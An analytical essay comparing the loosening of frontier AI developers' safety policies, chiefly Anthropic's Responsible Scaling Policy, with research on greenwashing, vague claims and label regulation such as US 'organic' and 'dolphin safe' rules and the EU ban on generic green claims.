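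| Rivals | Danger from other companies' models does not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's; restrictions may loosen in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may defend a decision to proceed by comparing its risks with those from rivals, if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| "Catastrophic risk" | Large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats", in the term's "plain meaning" |
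| Who judges the danger | Anthropic's staff, using tests with some preset thresholds, such as 50 per cent success on a list of tasks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" |
| Reporting | Test results after release, "where possible" | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models in internal use |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the company's ordinary shareholders that helps to choose its directors.

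Anthropic began to loosen the policy well before 2026. After the first year, it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that neither lapse had created much risk. In version 2.0, of October 2024, it extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the numerical margin with more general requirements, explaining that the old deadline had led to rushed testing. That is a sensible reason, but the lapses came to light because the first policy set numerical requirements, and version 2.0 had fewer of them.

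Anthropic made later changes shortly before it might have had to act on its promises. Version 1.0 of its policy committed it to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped that commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and activated its ASL-3 protections in May. Also in May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, saying that the threats in question didn't warrant protection against such insiders.

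On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had addressed the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding its promises, since a company may discover that a rule is badly written only when it has to apply it. Anthropic had also published a report on its newest model's sabotage risk, although it had concluded that the old rule did not require one.

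Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting its policy in February. It said the old policy had worked in some respects, for example by pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections planned for later levels. In the new policy, it added that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

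Anthropic said it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It openly changed its promise instead. Lowering the requirements to whatever the company could meet, while keeping the same labels, would have been a pure case of semantic dilution.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment but came to view the change more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it won't keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and that the old policy gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They add that the pause had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme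 emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the biggest change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, according to Williams and Freund. "Implied" is too weak a word for the 2023 text, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky's narrower point that Anthropic could always amend the policy is stronger, because version 1.0 set out a procedure for doing so.

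Anthropic also took on new duties in 2026, and an outsider could detect some breaches of them, such as going seven months without a risk report or skipping the yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. But these are duties to publish and to check, so Anthropic could fulfil them all and still release a model that its own report described as a serious danger.

Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information important to judging the risk, or if the Trust asks for a review. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically because AI has automated research, which Anthropic measures as a doubling of the rate of progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools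 greatly sped up research but other factors slowed progress enough to keep its overall rate constant. Both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay also depend on this definition.

### Which words stayed the same

Anthropic has kept the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" through every revision, but some of the policy's terms have changed meaning. In 2023, "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) could describe either a dangerous model or the protections it needed. From October 2024 it meant only the protections, and since February 2026 Anthropic has used the levels only for protections it already has in place, not to define what future models will need.

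The meaning of "catastrophic risk" has also changed. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed 5,000 people, and could not have made it without the model, the attack would match the scale given in the 2023 definition, but it is unclear whether it would count as one of the "most severe" harms in the 2026 text. Anthropic adds that it uses separate documents to address laws that define the term with specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53. The term's meaning can therefore differ between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal documents.

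In the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, however, Anthropic changed the wording as well as the obligation. It now presents protections it had once committed to as "recommendations" for the whole industry, and describes its new safety targets as public goals, "not hard commitments". It also publishes old versions and a list of changes, so a careful reader can see what it withdrew. But a customer or legislator who hears only that Anthropic follows the policy can't tell that it has narrowed its promise to pause.

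### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the word "responsible" out of the names of their policies, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework, but both still kept the main decisions inside the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a threshold and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, internal councils review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold.

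Both companies also said they might relax their commitments in response to rivals. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. An outsider could catch OpenAI relaxing a requirement without announcing it, but Google DeepMind's condition includes no comparable step to check.

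*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a shared standards body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could take the judgement about thresholds away from the company with a product to launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without agreed standards of measurement, a way to tell the right people about a failed test, and a rule that makes the company fix what the testers find.

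## What research on greenwashing shows about vague claims

Researchers have studied vague environmental claims for longer than vague claims about AI, and with much better data. A shopper who reads "eco-friendly" on a bottle cannot observe what the claim is about, and neither can someone who reads that a company develops AI responsibly.

### Claims that buyers cannot check

Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Environmental impact is often a quality of this kind, as Harbaugh, Maxwell and Rousillon point out in their work on eco-labels. A shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it and find out whether it shrinks by washing it, but can't tell from using it how much the dye works polluted a river. Companies can use a label to prove a quality that buyers can't see, but buyers often don't know whether the label's standard is easy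 or hard to meet.

Firms therefore risk little by making empty claims. A restaurant that advertises delicious food soon loses the customers who disagree, but someone who buys "natural" washing powder can't tell by using it whether the claim is true. Buyers also have little reason to pay more for the real thing if they can't tell it from an imitation, so firms have little reason to supply it.

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) explains why firms greenwash. It defines greenwashing as a poor environmental record combined with favourable publicity about it. By this definition, a firm can become a greenwasher without changing its advertising, if its record gets worse. Delmas and Burbano call firms that have good records but don't publicise them "silent green firms".

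"The Drivers of Greenwashing" (2011) identifies weak and unpredictable regulation as the main cause of greenwashing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Firms also found it hard to predict which claims the agency would challenge. In 2009 it charged Kmart for calling its disposable plates "biodegradable". The plates might have rotted in compost, but not within a reasonable time in the landfills where such plates usually end up.

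Greenwashing can also have causes within the firm. A marketing department may overstate a product's merits because nobody in product development has corrected it. Managers may announce a green plan intending to pay for it later, then put off the spending. A firm can therefore greenwash without anyone deciding to deceive. Delmas and Burbano based this account on existing research and individual cases and did not test it, so it doesn't show how often each cause occurs.

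The best-known counts of greenwashing come from TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) reports that in 2009 TerraChoice found fault with 98 per cent of 2,219 products that made green claims, but the faults ranged from vagueness to outright lies. In TerraChoice's 2007 survey, the most common fault was the "hidden tradeoff", which means praising one green feature, such as recycled paper, while ignoring other effects that may matter more. It accounted for 57 per cent of products, and TerraChoice said that such claims are not usually false.

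### How punishing exaggeration can produce silence

Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social record while withholding bad news. By this definition, a firm can greenwash even if everything it says is true. For example, a cruise line cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of progress when it had installed the equipment on only 3 of its 26 ships.

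In their economic model, a firm has two projects, each of which either succeeds or fails environmentally. The manager may or may not learn each result. He can publish or withhold what he knows, but he can't lie, because outsiders can verify whatever he publishes. Investors value the firm based on what it has published and the usual odds of success. If the firm reports a success and says nothing about the other project, an activist investigates. If the activist finds that the manager hid a failure, the activist punishes the firm, for example with a boycott. The activist doesn't punish the firm for failures that the manager disclosed or didn't know about.

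The choice is difficult only for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose that a success adds 10 to the firm's value and a failure adds nothing, and that managers have an even chance of learning each result. A trusted firm's projects succeed 80 per cent of the time and a distrusted firm's 30 per cent. The activist either does nothing or imposes an expected penalty of 6, which could be a 30 per cent chance of losing 20. Solving the model with these invented numbers gives the following values for the two projects together, after subtracting any expected penalty:

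| What the manager reports | Trusted firm, no penalty | Trusted firm, penalty | Distrusted firm, no penalty | Distrusted firm, penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the success | 16.7 | 12 | 11.8 | 7 |
| Nothing | 13.3 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a trusted firm and a distrusted firm both do best by reporting only their successful result when there is no penalty for greenwash. With a penalty, the distrusted firm reports both results, because investors expect the worst if it says nothing. The trusted firm says nothing, because investors give it the benefit of the doubt. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that attacks on greenwash always reduce it in the model, but can make some firms "clam up" instead of becoming more open.

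Firms can benefit from silence because investors can't tell whether a quiet manager is hiding a failure or doesn't know of one. In this example, saying nothing is better than reporting both results for any firm whose projects succeed more than 67 per cent of the time. If managers had a 90 per cent chance of learning each result, the threshold would rise to 91 per cent. Lyon and Maxwell see a case for policies that encourage environmental management systems, because these systems give managers better information about their own firms and discourage greenwash by firms with poor prospects.

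Some evidence suggests that real managers think this way. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews from 2005 in which many managers in charge of social responsibility worried that publicity would look self-serving, and many publicized their work little or not at all. They also contrast BP with Exxon. Activists denounced BP at the 2002 Earth Summit after it had advertised its efforts on climate change, while Exxon, which openly doubted climate change, attracted less attention. These examples show that firms have a reason to keep quiet, but not how much useful information the public loses.

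The model also covers only half-truths, not vague claims. It assumes that managers can publish only facts that outsiders can verify, but a real manager can replace "we treat wastewater on 3 of our 26 ships" with "we care about the oceans". A campaign against half-truths could therefore push firms towards vaguer claims as well as silence.

### Half-truths in company reports

From 1995 to 2003, American electricity companies could report cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government register. The rules let a company report on a single successful project and omit its total emissions. Lyon and Maxwell describe research showing that companies in the programme reported reductions while their actual emissions rose, and that companies that stayed out reduced theirs.

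*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) summarises a much larger study of what companies choose to reveal, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. For that study, they used data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They measured selective disclosure as the difference between the share of a company's relevant environmental indicators for which it publishes figures and the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators represent.

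In a draft of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway company that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81 per cent. If those 22 cause only 51 per cent of the company's environmental damage, its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51, or 0.30. The company looks open, but the five pollutants it left out cause nearly half the damage.

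Marquis and colleagues found that more damaging companies were less selective in what they disclosed, although they have more to hide. They attribute this to scrutiny, because the effect was especially strong in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. The distrusted firm in Lyon and Maxwell's model behaves similarly, reporting everything because people are watching it.

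The study estimated damage from each company's revenue in each industry, so an unusually clean steelworks could look as damaging as a dirty one of the same size. It also gave a score of zero both to companies that published nothing and to those that published everything. Leaving out the companies that published nothing hardly changed the results, but the score still can't show whether scrutiny drives companies to stop publishing.

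### What the European Commission's review found

For *Environmental claims in the EU* (McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues, 2020), a review by consultants for the European Commission, researchers screened 1,305 products and services in online shops and 1,616 advertisements, covering 52 kinds of product in 15 countries. They found explicit environmental claims, in words or logos, on 35 per cent of them. The most common type, found on 21 per cent, was a general claim whose environmental benefit was unclear. The screeners judged, subjectively, that 23 per cent carried at least one potentially misleading claim.

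Legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims, checking whether it was clear, accurate and backed by evidence. They classed a claim as misleading if it failed any of these tests. They judged 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated. Many failed more than one test, and 80 claims, or 53.3 per cent, were misleading.

That percentage does not apply to green claims in general, because McGuinn and colleagues deliberately favoured claims that the screeners had already thought misleading and gave low priority to official labels. They wanted to understand how claims mislead, and described their conclusions as qualitative. Yet the European Commission's *Green claims* page says that "53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information". The Commission's *Consumer protection* text more carefully refers to 53.3 per cent of "examined" claims. In a separate sweep,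 European authorities also picked claims that already looked dubious. The newspaper Dawn reported that they suspected 42 per cent of the 344 online claims of being false or deceptive.

Twelve of the claims were accurate and substantiated but still failed because they were unclear. For example, a dairy advertised milk as "naturally from Ireland", and only further research showed that the milk was organic. A vague claim therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad. Other claims sounded exact but depended on a definition that buyers didn't know. A screener accepted a description of shoes as "eco-leather", but the shoes were synthetic, and Italian rules reserve the term for certain products of animal origin.

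### More labels, but not more understanding

Environmental labels have multiplied while these problems persisted. *An Analysis of the Growth in Environmental Labelling and Information Schemes* (Gruère, 2015) counts 544 schemes introduced between 1970 and 2012, and finds that growth was rapid but slowing. Hot or Cool cites an index that listed 456 ecolabels in 2024. The two counts probably used different rules, so they don't show a decline. The European Commission reports 230 sustainability labels and 100 green energy labels in the European Union, and says that half of all green labels have weak or no verification.

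Buyers struggle to tell these labels apart. Darnell, Ji and Potoski, who studied 189 prominent eco-labels, note that shoppers can't readily find out at the point of sale how strict a label's rules are. In a survey the Commission published in 2023, *EU Ecolabel use and recognition rise*, 69 per cent of people believed that all products with the EU's official label met strict environmental criteria, but only 56 per cent thought the label guaranteed environmental excellence. These answers measure trust, which doesn't require knowing the label's criteria. In the 2020 review, the label "biological" on washing powder that contains stain-removing enzymes misled even some of the legal experts.

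More specific wording seems to help. In an experiment with 233 participants, Atkinson found that people trusted labels with specific claims more than labels with general ones, and had a better opinion of the product. Firms still have a reason to stay vague, because a specific claim needs a specific achievement behind it and gives critics something to disprove.

### A label that anyone can use

Careless firms can ruin a label for careful ones. Suppose ten firms sell similar products, and three are careful, spending 10 each to protect the environment. Buyers will pay a premium of 12 for a product they know comes from a careful firm. They can't tell which firms are careful, but they know what share of the firms using the label are, so they pay a premium of 12 times that share.

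| Firms using the label | Chance that a user is careful | Premium | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three careful firms | 100% | 12 | 2 | – |
| Three careful, one careless | 75% | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| All ten | 30% | 3.6 | −6.4 | 3.6 |

The label covers the cost of being careful only if at least five in six of the firms using it are careful. If one careless firm joins three careful ones, it no longer does. The careful firms may then stop taking care, which would make the label worthless to everyone.

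Even the first row is unstable, because each careful firm gains 2 but could gain 12 by keeping the label and no longer taking care, at least until buyers found out. Unless firms have another reason to be careful, the label needs a check that keeps careless firms out, and a careful firm can pay at most 2 for it. If the check costs 3, a careful firm loses money even when the label is accurate.

The example assumes that buyers keep track of how many of the firms using the word are careful. If they don't, they may go on paying 12 for years, and the careless firms will profit without the careful ones losing anything. In 2009, TerraChoice found fault with almost every product it checked, yet Delmas and Burbano quote an estimate of $230 billion for that year's green sales and a forecast of rapid growth. Buyers evidently hadn't given up on the word "green", either because they still believed it or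 because they had found some sellers they trusted.

### Effects on accountability

The review for the Commission found an average of two explicit claims on each item that had any. At one day per claim, checking its whole sample would have taken about 2,000 working days. Experts also reached different verdicts on very similar claims, so a regulator might spend a day checking a claim and still lose the argument. But nobody timed vague and exact claims separately, and some exact claims need laboratory work, so the evidence that vagueness itself makes checking slower is indirect.

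There is better evidence that loose reporting prevents comparison. Someone who ranked electricity companies by what they told the American register could have placed a company with rising emissions above one that had cut its emissions and reported nothing. The railway company's 22 published figures would mislead in a similar way if a rival published only the five that mattered most.

Honest firms plausibly gain less, but this is largely theoretical. The European Commission says that firms making a genuine effort face unfair competition, and Delmas and Burbano warn that cynical buyers could erode the market, but neither measured the loss. The Commission (2018) also cites a June 2011 survey in which trust in environmental labels had fallen, though trust can fall for many reasons.

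The idea that voluntary claims delay regulation is conjecture. Delmas and Burbano mention that General Electric advertised its environmental work in its "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean-air requirements, but this doesn't show that the advertising weakened the rules. Vague claims can also lead to regulation. In March 2023, the Commission used the 2020 review to support its proposal for stricter rules on green claims.

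### How far the analogy reaches

Elsayed compares greenwashing with "AI washing" and argues that both rely on claims that outsiders struggle to verify. But much of the account concerns companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, which customers can often discover by using the product. For example, a firm that buys software advertised with "99 per cent accuracy" can count its mistakes. Safety is closer to a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. A hospital could use a model for years without learning whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

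Far fewer companies sell frontier models than sell detergent. In the example of the ten firms, a careless firm harms the others because buyers can't tell them apart. But buyers know the leading AI developers by name, so an empty safety claim from one needn't make the others' claims worthless. A handful of companies is also easier to watch, and the results of Marquis and colleagues suggest that scrutiny makes reporting less selective.

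Scrutiny may also lead developers to disclose less. When Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, it exposed itself to criticism that a company with no published deadline would have avoided. If critics focus on the developers that publish the most, then by the logic of Lyon and Maxwell's model, a trusted developer may be better off publishing less. Requiring every developer to publish would remove that option.

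Many buyers of AI are large businesses and governments, which, unlike shoppers, can hire experts and write tests into a contract. A bank can require a developer to show how often a model wrongly rejects loan applications, whatever the developer means by "safe". But large buyers mostly test for the risks they bear themselves. The bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model gives useful help with making a nerve agent.

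Most of the people such a weapon would kill are not the developer's customers. Pollution also harms outsiders, but some shoppers pay extra for green goods out of conscience. If buyers in the earlier example valued care at 8 instead of 12, a developer would lose money on care that costs 10, even with an honest label. Clearer claims alone therefore can't give developers enough reason to prevent harms of this kind. Liability or regulation could give them that reason by making carelessness expensive.

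The analogy is weakest on measurement. Marquis and Toffel used damage estimates that put a price on each pollutant, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. Experts can dispute the prices, but having them makes it possible to add up different kinds of harm and see how much of the total a company has not disclosed. Nobody has an agreed list of the dangers of a frontier model, let alone a price for each. Regulators could make every developer publish results from the same 27 tests, which would make the companies easier to compare, but the regulators could not say what share of the danger those tests cover.

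## "Organic", "dolphin safe" and the EU ban on generic green claims

Legislators have sometimes tried to protect an environmental term by giving it a legal meaning. The United States did this in 1990 for "organic" and "dolphin safe". In 2024 the European Union left words such as "green" undefined but banned sellers from using them without proof. Such a law can preserve a word's meaning without bringing what people wanted from the label, such as cleaner farming or fewer dead dolphins.

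### "Organic" in the United States

In 1990 Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act to replace the differing standards under which American states and private groups certified organic food with national ones. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then wrote detailed rules, which took full effect in October 2002. A farm or factory that wants to sell food as organic applies to a USDA-accredited certifier, either a state agency or a private organisation. The certifier reviews the applicant's written plan and inspects the site every year. Anyone who knowingly sells food as organic in breach of the Act faces a civil penalty, originally up to $10,000 and since raised for inflation.

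"Natural" has no comparable definition. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most packaged food, has an informal policy that a natural food contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people wouldn't normally expect in it. The policy doesn't cover pesticides, and no certifier checks the product before it goes on sale, so a company can call its corn chips natural even if the farmer sprayed the corn with chemicals that the organic rules forbid.

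Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower and organic inspector from Maine, thought that the 2002 rules were laxer than the Act. He sued the department that October, representing himself, according to the Cornucopia Institute's *Lax labeling claim gains steam in court*. He lost in the district court, but in January 2005 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, agreed with him on three points, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

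- Companies could not use synthetic substances when processing organic food.
- Farmers converting a dairy herd could not give it feed that was only 80 per cent organic for the first nine months of the one-year conversion.
- Companies could not use a non-organic ingredient just because no organic version was on sale. Officials first had to review that ingredient individually.

The decision in *Harvey v. Veneman* alarmed food companies. Supermarket News reported that the rules allowed 38 synthetic substances, including baking powder, and that the decision threatened the labels of most processed organic products. Americans spent $13.8 billion on organic food that year, according to *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (Fiser, 2007). Beyond Pesticides (2005), a campaign group that had supported Harvey in court, said that an overwhelming majority of organic consumers didn't expect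 synthetic ingredients in processed food.

Congress amended the Act before the end of 2005, in what the First Circuit later called "an obvious effort to save some of the challenged regulations", and approved synthetic substances stayed in organic food. Harvey had shown that a single blueberry grower could hold a government department to a statute, but Congress could still rewrite it. The amendment loosened the meaning of "organic" openly, and anyone can compare the two versions of the Act.

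A statute is also less useful to challengers where its wording is unclear. USDA allows certifiers to approve tomatoes and berries as organic even when they are grown without soil, in water or in containers. The Center for Food Safety's *New USDA Rule Boosts Organic Integrity* (2023) describes a lawsuit that the group and others brought to stop this. The Act requires crop plans to foster soil fertility, but USDA read this requirement as applying only to farms that use soil. A federal appeals court let that reading stand in 2022.

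Many people in the organic movement felt that the approval of soil-less crops removed the original point of the word. The movement grew out of the idea that healthy soil produces healthy food, and many also associated "organic" with small farms, local sales and good treatment of animals and workers. The law kept mainly what an inspector could check, such as which substances a farm uses. So a huge farm that ships salad across the country can qualify, while a small farmer who shares all the older ideals but has no certificate generally can't call her crops organic. (Farms with organic sales of $5,000 a year or less are exempt from certification.) In response, some farmers have created an additional label, run by the Real Organic Project, for certified farms that grow their crops in soil and keep their animals on pasture.

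These critics are right that the legal definition is narrower than the movement's. But narrowing it also made the term enforceable, because an inspector can check a farm's records for banned pesticides but can't easily measure the farm's commitment to the local community.

Fraud can undermine a label without changing its definition. Organic grain looks like any other grain, so buyers rely on paperwork. Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer whose business was certified, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, but most of it was not organic. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison for wire fraud. The legal definition made clear what he had lied about, but he still got away with it for years.

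USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) tightened the rules for organic businesses from 19 March 2024, to make food easier to trace from farm to market. According to the National Law Review's *Implementation of Strengthening Organic Enforcement Rule Begins this Month* (2024), most importers, brokers and traders now need certification, as do businesses that store organic products. Organic imports also need a National Organic Program certificate.

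Some early evidence suggests that businesses are complying. In the Non-GMO Report's *Organic farmers, certifiers express concerns about USDA Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule* (2025), a USDA official says that up to 95 per cent of import certificates are valid. But a valid certificate can accompany grain it doesn't cover, so this figure doesn't measure the amount of fraud.

"Organic" has kept most of the meaning that Congress gave it, apart from the change on synthetic substances. The label gives reasonable assurance that a farm avoided most synthetic pesticides. The rules don't set targets for cleaner rivers, more wildlife or better health, so a buyer who hopes for these is relying on research into organic farming in general rather than on a certifier's checks of that farm.

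### "Dolphin safe" and the courts

In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna gather beneath groups of dolphins. From the late 1950s, fishing crews chased the dolphins with boats, helicopters and explosives, then closed a large net, called a purse seine, around both the dolphins and the tuna. This method killed more than six million dolphins, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in *Earth Island Institute v. Hogarth* (Schroeder, 2007).

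In 1990 Congress barred sellers from labelling tuna "dolphin safe" if the crew had intentionally encircled dolphins to catch it. American shoppers overwhelmingly chose tuna with the label. Foreign sellers whose crews still encircled dolphins, mostly from Mexico and South America, soon lost the American market and began to lobby for a looser definition. The American government agreed with several Latin American countries to ask Congress for one. Under it, tuna caught by encircling dolphins could carry the label as long as nobody saw a dolphin killed or seriously injured while the net was out.

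Suppose a crew chases a group of dolphins, encircles them and releases them all alive, but a calf loses its mother in the chase and starves two days later. The tuna is not dolphin safe under the 1990 definition, but it is under the looser one because the observer on the boat saw no death.

Congress agreed in 1997 to loosen the definition, but only if the secretary of commerce found that encirclement was not having a significant adverse impact on the depleted dolphin populations. It set deadlines of 1999 for an initial finding and 2002 for a final one. It also specified three studies, including examinations of dead dolphins and an experiment in which researchers would repeatedly chase and capture live ones.

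In 1999 the secretary reported "insufficient evidence" of harm and treated this as permission to change the label. Environmental groups sued. In *Brower v. Evans* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had required a yes-or-no answer and that the department had not done two of the three studies. ELR's summary, *Brower v. Evans*, describes the secretary's finding as an abuse of discretion.

The secretary's officials issued a final finding of no significant adverse impact on 31 December 2002. Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, and its allies sued within hours, according to Progressive Grocer's *Government Sued Over 'Dolphin Safe' Labeling*. They won again in the district court, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Earth Island Institute v. Hogarth* for three reasons.

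First, the studies were far too small. The government's scientists had calculated that they needed to examine 300 dead dolphins from each of two populations, or 600 in all, but they examined 56. The department argued that the statute didn't specify a number, and Schroeder observed that by that reasoning examining a single dolphin would have been enough.

Second, the evidence didn't support the finding. The dolphins were not recovering as expected, and the government's scientists doubted that a change in the ocean was the cause. Observers recorded too few deaths to account for the slow recovery, but crews could also be killing dolphins indirectly, for example by separating mothers from calves or exhausting animals that died later. The scientists thought these indirect deaths could plausibly make up the difference, but they couldn't estimate the total. The department treated this uncertainty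 as evidence that the fishery was harmless.

Third, politics had influenced the finding. On 11 December 2002, staff wrote in talking points that the science did not support a finding of no significant impact. Five days later, a new version emphasised relations with other countries. According to that version, "we think we can package either decision" to show that the agency cared about conservation.

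The court cancelled the finding, so the strict definition stayed in force unless Congress changed it. The judges declined to order the government to police labels more actively, although the district court had ordered this. They also had trouble summarising the definition. Bowling, in *"Dolphin Safe" Tuna Retains Its Meaning*, reports that under their April ruling, "dolphin safe" would still mean that the crew had not used purse-seine nets. The definition allows these nets if the crew doesn't encircle dolphins with them. In July the judges replaced a sentence in the opinion with a reference to the statute.

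### Why outsiders could defend the word

The law's wording helped Earth Island win. It defined "dolphin safe" by whether boats had encircled dolphins, which an observer on board could see, so nobody had to argue about what "safe" meant in general. Congress had also specified what evidence would justify changing the definition, which studies had to produce it and when they were due. Without those conditions, the groups could still have argued that the science was weak, but judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions.

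The plaintiffs could also sue because American law allows people affected by a federal agency's action to ask a court to cancel it if it is arbitrary or contrary to statute. The court then reviews the agency's records, which is how the two sets of talking points came to light. People who objected when the government removed "safety" from the US AI Safety Institute's name had no comparable case, because no statute had required the name or defined the word.

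Even with a good statute, the groups had to litigate for about eight years, and they were established organisations with experienced lawyers. Congress could also have undone everything they won with a single vote to loosen the definition, as it largely did with Harvey's win. Both *Harvey* and *Hogarth* show that a statutory definition can stop the agency that administers it from weakening a word's meaning, but the legislature can still change the definition.

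### Mexico's complaint, and the dolphins

In October 2008 Mexico challenged the 1990 Act, the US government's labelling rules and the *Hogarth* ruling at the World Trade Organization (WTO, 2015). It argued that the label discriminated against Mexican tuna, and in 2012 the WTO's appeal judges partly agreed. The United States was strict about encirclement in the eastern Pacific but asked much less of crews that killed dolphins by other methods in other oceans.

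Mexico's case had a serious point, because a shopper who reads "dolphin safe" probably cares whether dolphins died, whichever ocean they lived in. Earth Island's campaigners dismissed one of the WTO's adverse rulings as a ploy to sacrifice dolphins, according to Palmer, in *World Trade Organization Attacks Dolphin Safe Label*. The United States responded to the dispute in 2013 by making the label somewhat stricter, tightening its requirements for other fisheries instead of relaxing the ban on encirclement. In 2017 the WTO authorised Mexico to impose trade sanctions of $163 million a year, but its appeal judges accepted the revised American rules in 2018.

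The label probably also saved dolphins, though it is hard to say how many. Recorded deaths in the eastern Pacific fell from more than 100,000 a year in the mid-1980s to fewer than 2,000 by 2004. The American market gave fleets a strong reason to stop encircling dolphins, but the label wasn't the only cause of the decline. Many crews, including Mexico's, kept encircling them under an international agreement that put an observer on each large boat and required practices to reduce harm, and these crews also killed far fewer dolphins.

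The dolphin populations had not recovered by the time of the 2007 ruling either, when experts estimated their growth at between −2 and 2 per cent a year. The label also covers only harm to dolphins. Crews that avoid dolphins often set their nets around floating objects instead, which tends to catch more sharks, turtles and young tuna. "Dolphin safe" is accurate about dolphins, but someone who takes it to mean that the fishing was good for the ocean as a whole may be wrong.

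### The European ban on generic claims

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has barred sellers from making generic environmental claims to consumers unless they can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". The directive does not define "green", but lists it among 12 examples of generic claims, along with "eco-friendly" and "gentle on the environment".

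The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) lists three ways a seller can supply the proof. The product can meet the criteria for the EU Ecolabel, the Union's official environmental label. It can meet the criteria for an officially recognised national or regional label of the same type, such as Germany's Blue Angel. Or it can reach the top level under another European law, such as the best energy class for a refrigerator. The proof must also match the claim. If the seller explains the claim clearly and prominently in the same place, the claim is no longer generic, though it must still be true.

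| Claim | Does the directive allow it? |
|---|---|
| "Climate-friendly packaging", with no explanation | Only with recognised proof of excellent performance |
| Packaging made using only renewable energy | Yes, if true, because the claim is specific |
| "Energy efficient", on an appliance in the top energy class | Yes |
| "Biodegradable", based on an Ecolabel with no criterion for biodegradability | No, because the proof doesn't match the claim |
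| "Responsible", based only on environmental performance | No, because the word also suggests good social conduct |
| "Climate neutral", for a flight whose airline pays for tree planting | No |
| "Eco", on food that meets the EU's organic rules | Yes, because a separate law on organic food protects the term |

The directive also bans companies from describing a whole product as recycled if only the packaging is, and from presenting something the law requires of every competitor as a special merit. A company that promises better performance in future must have a public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly.

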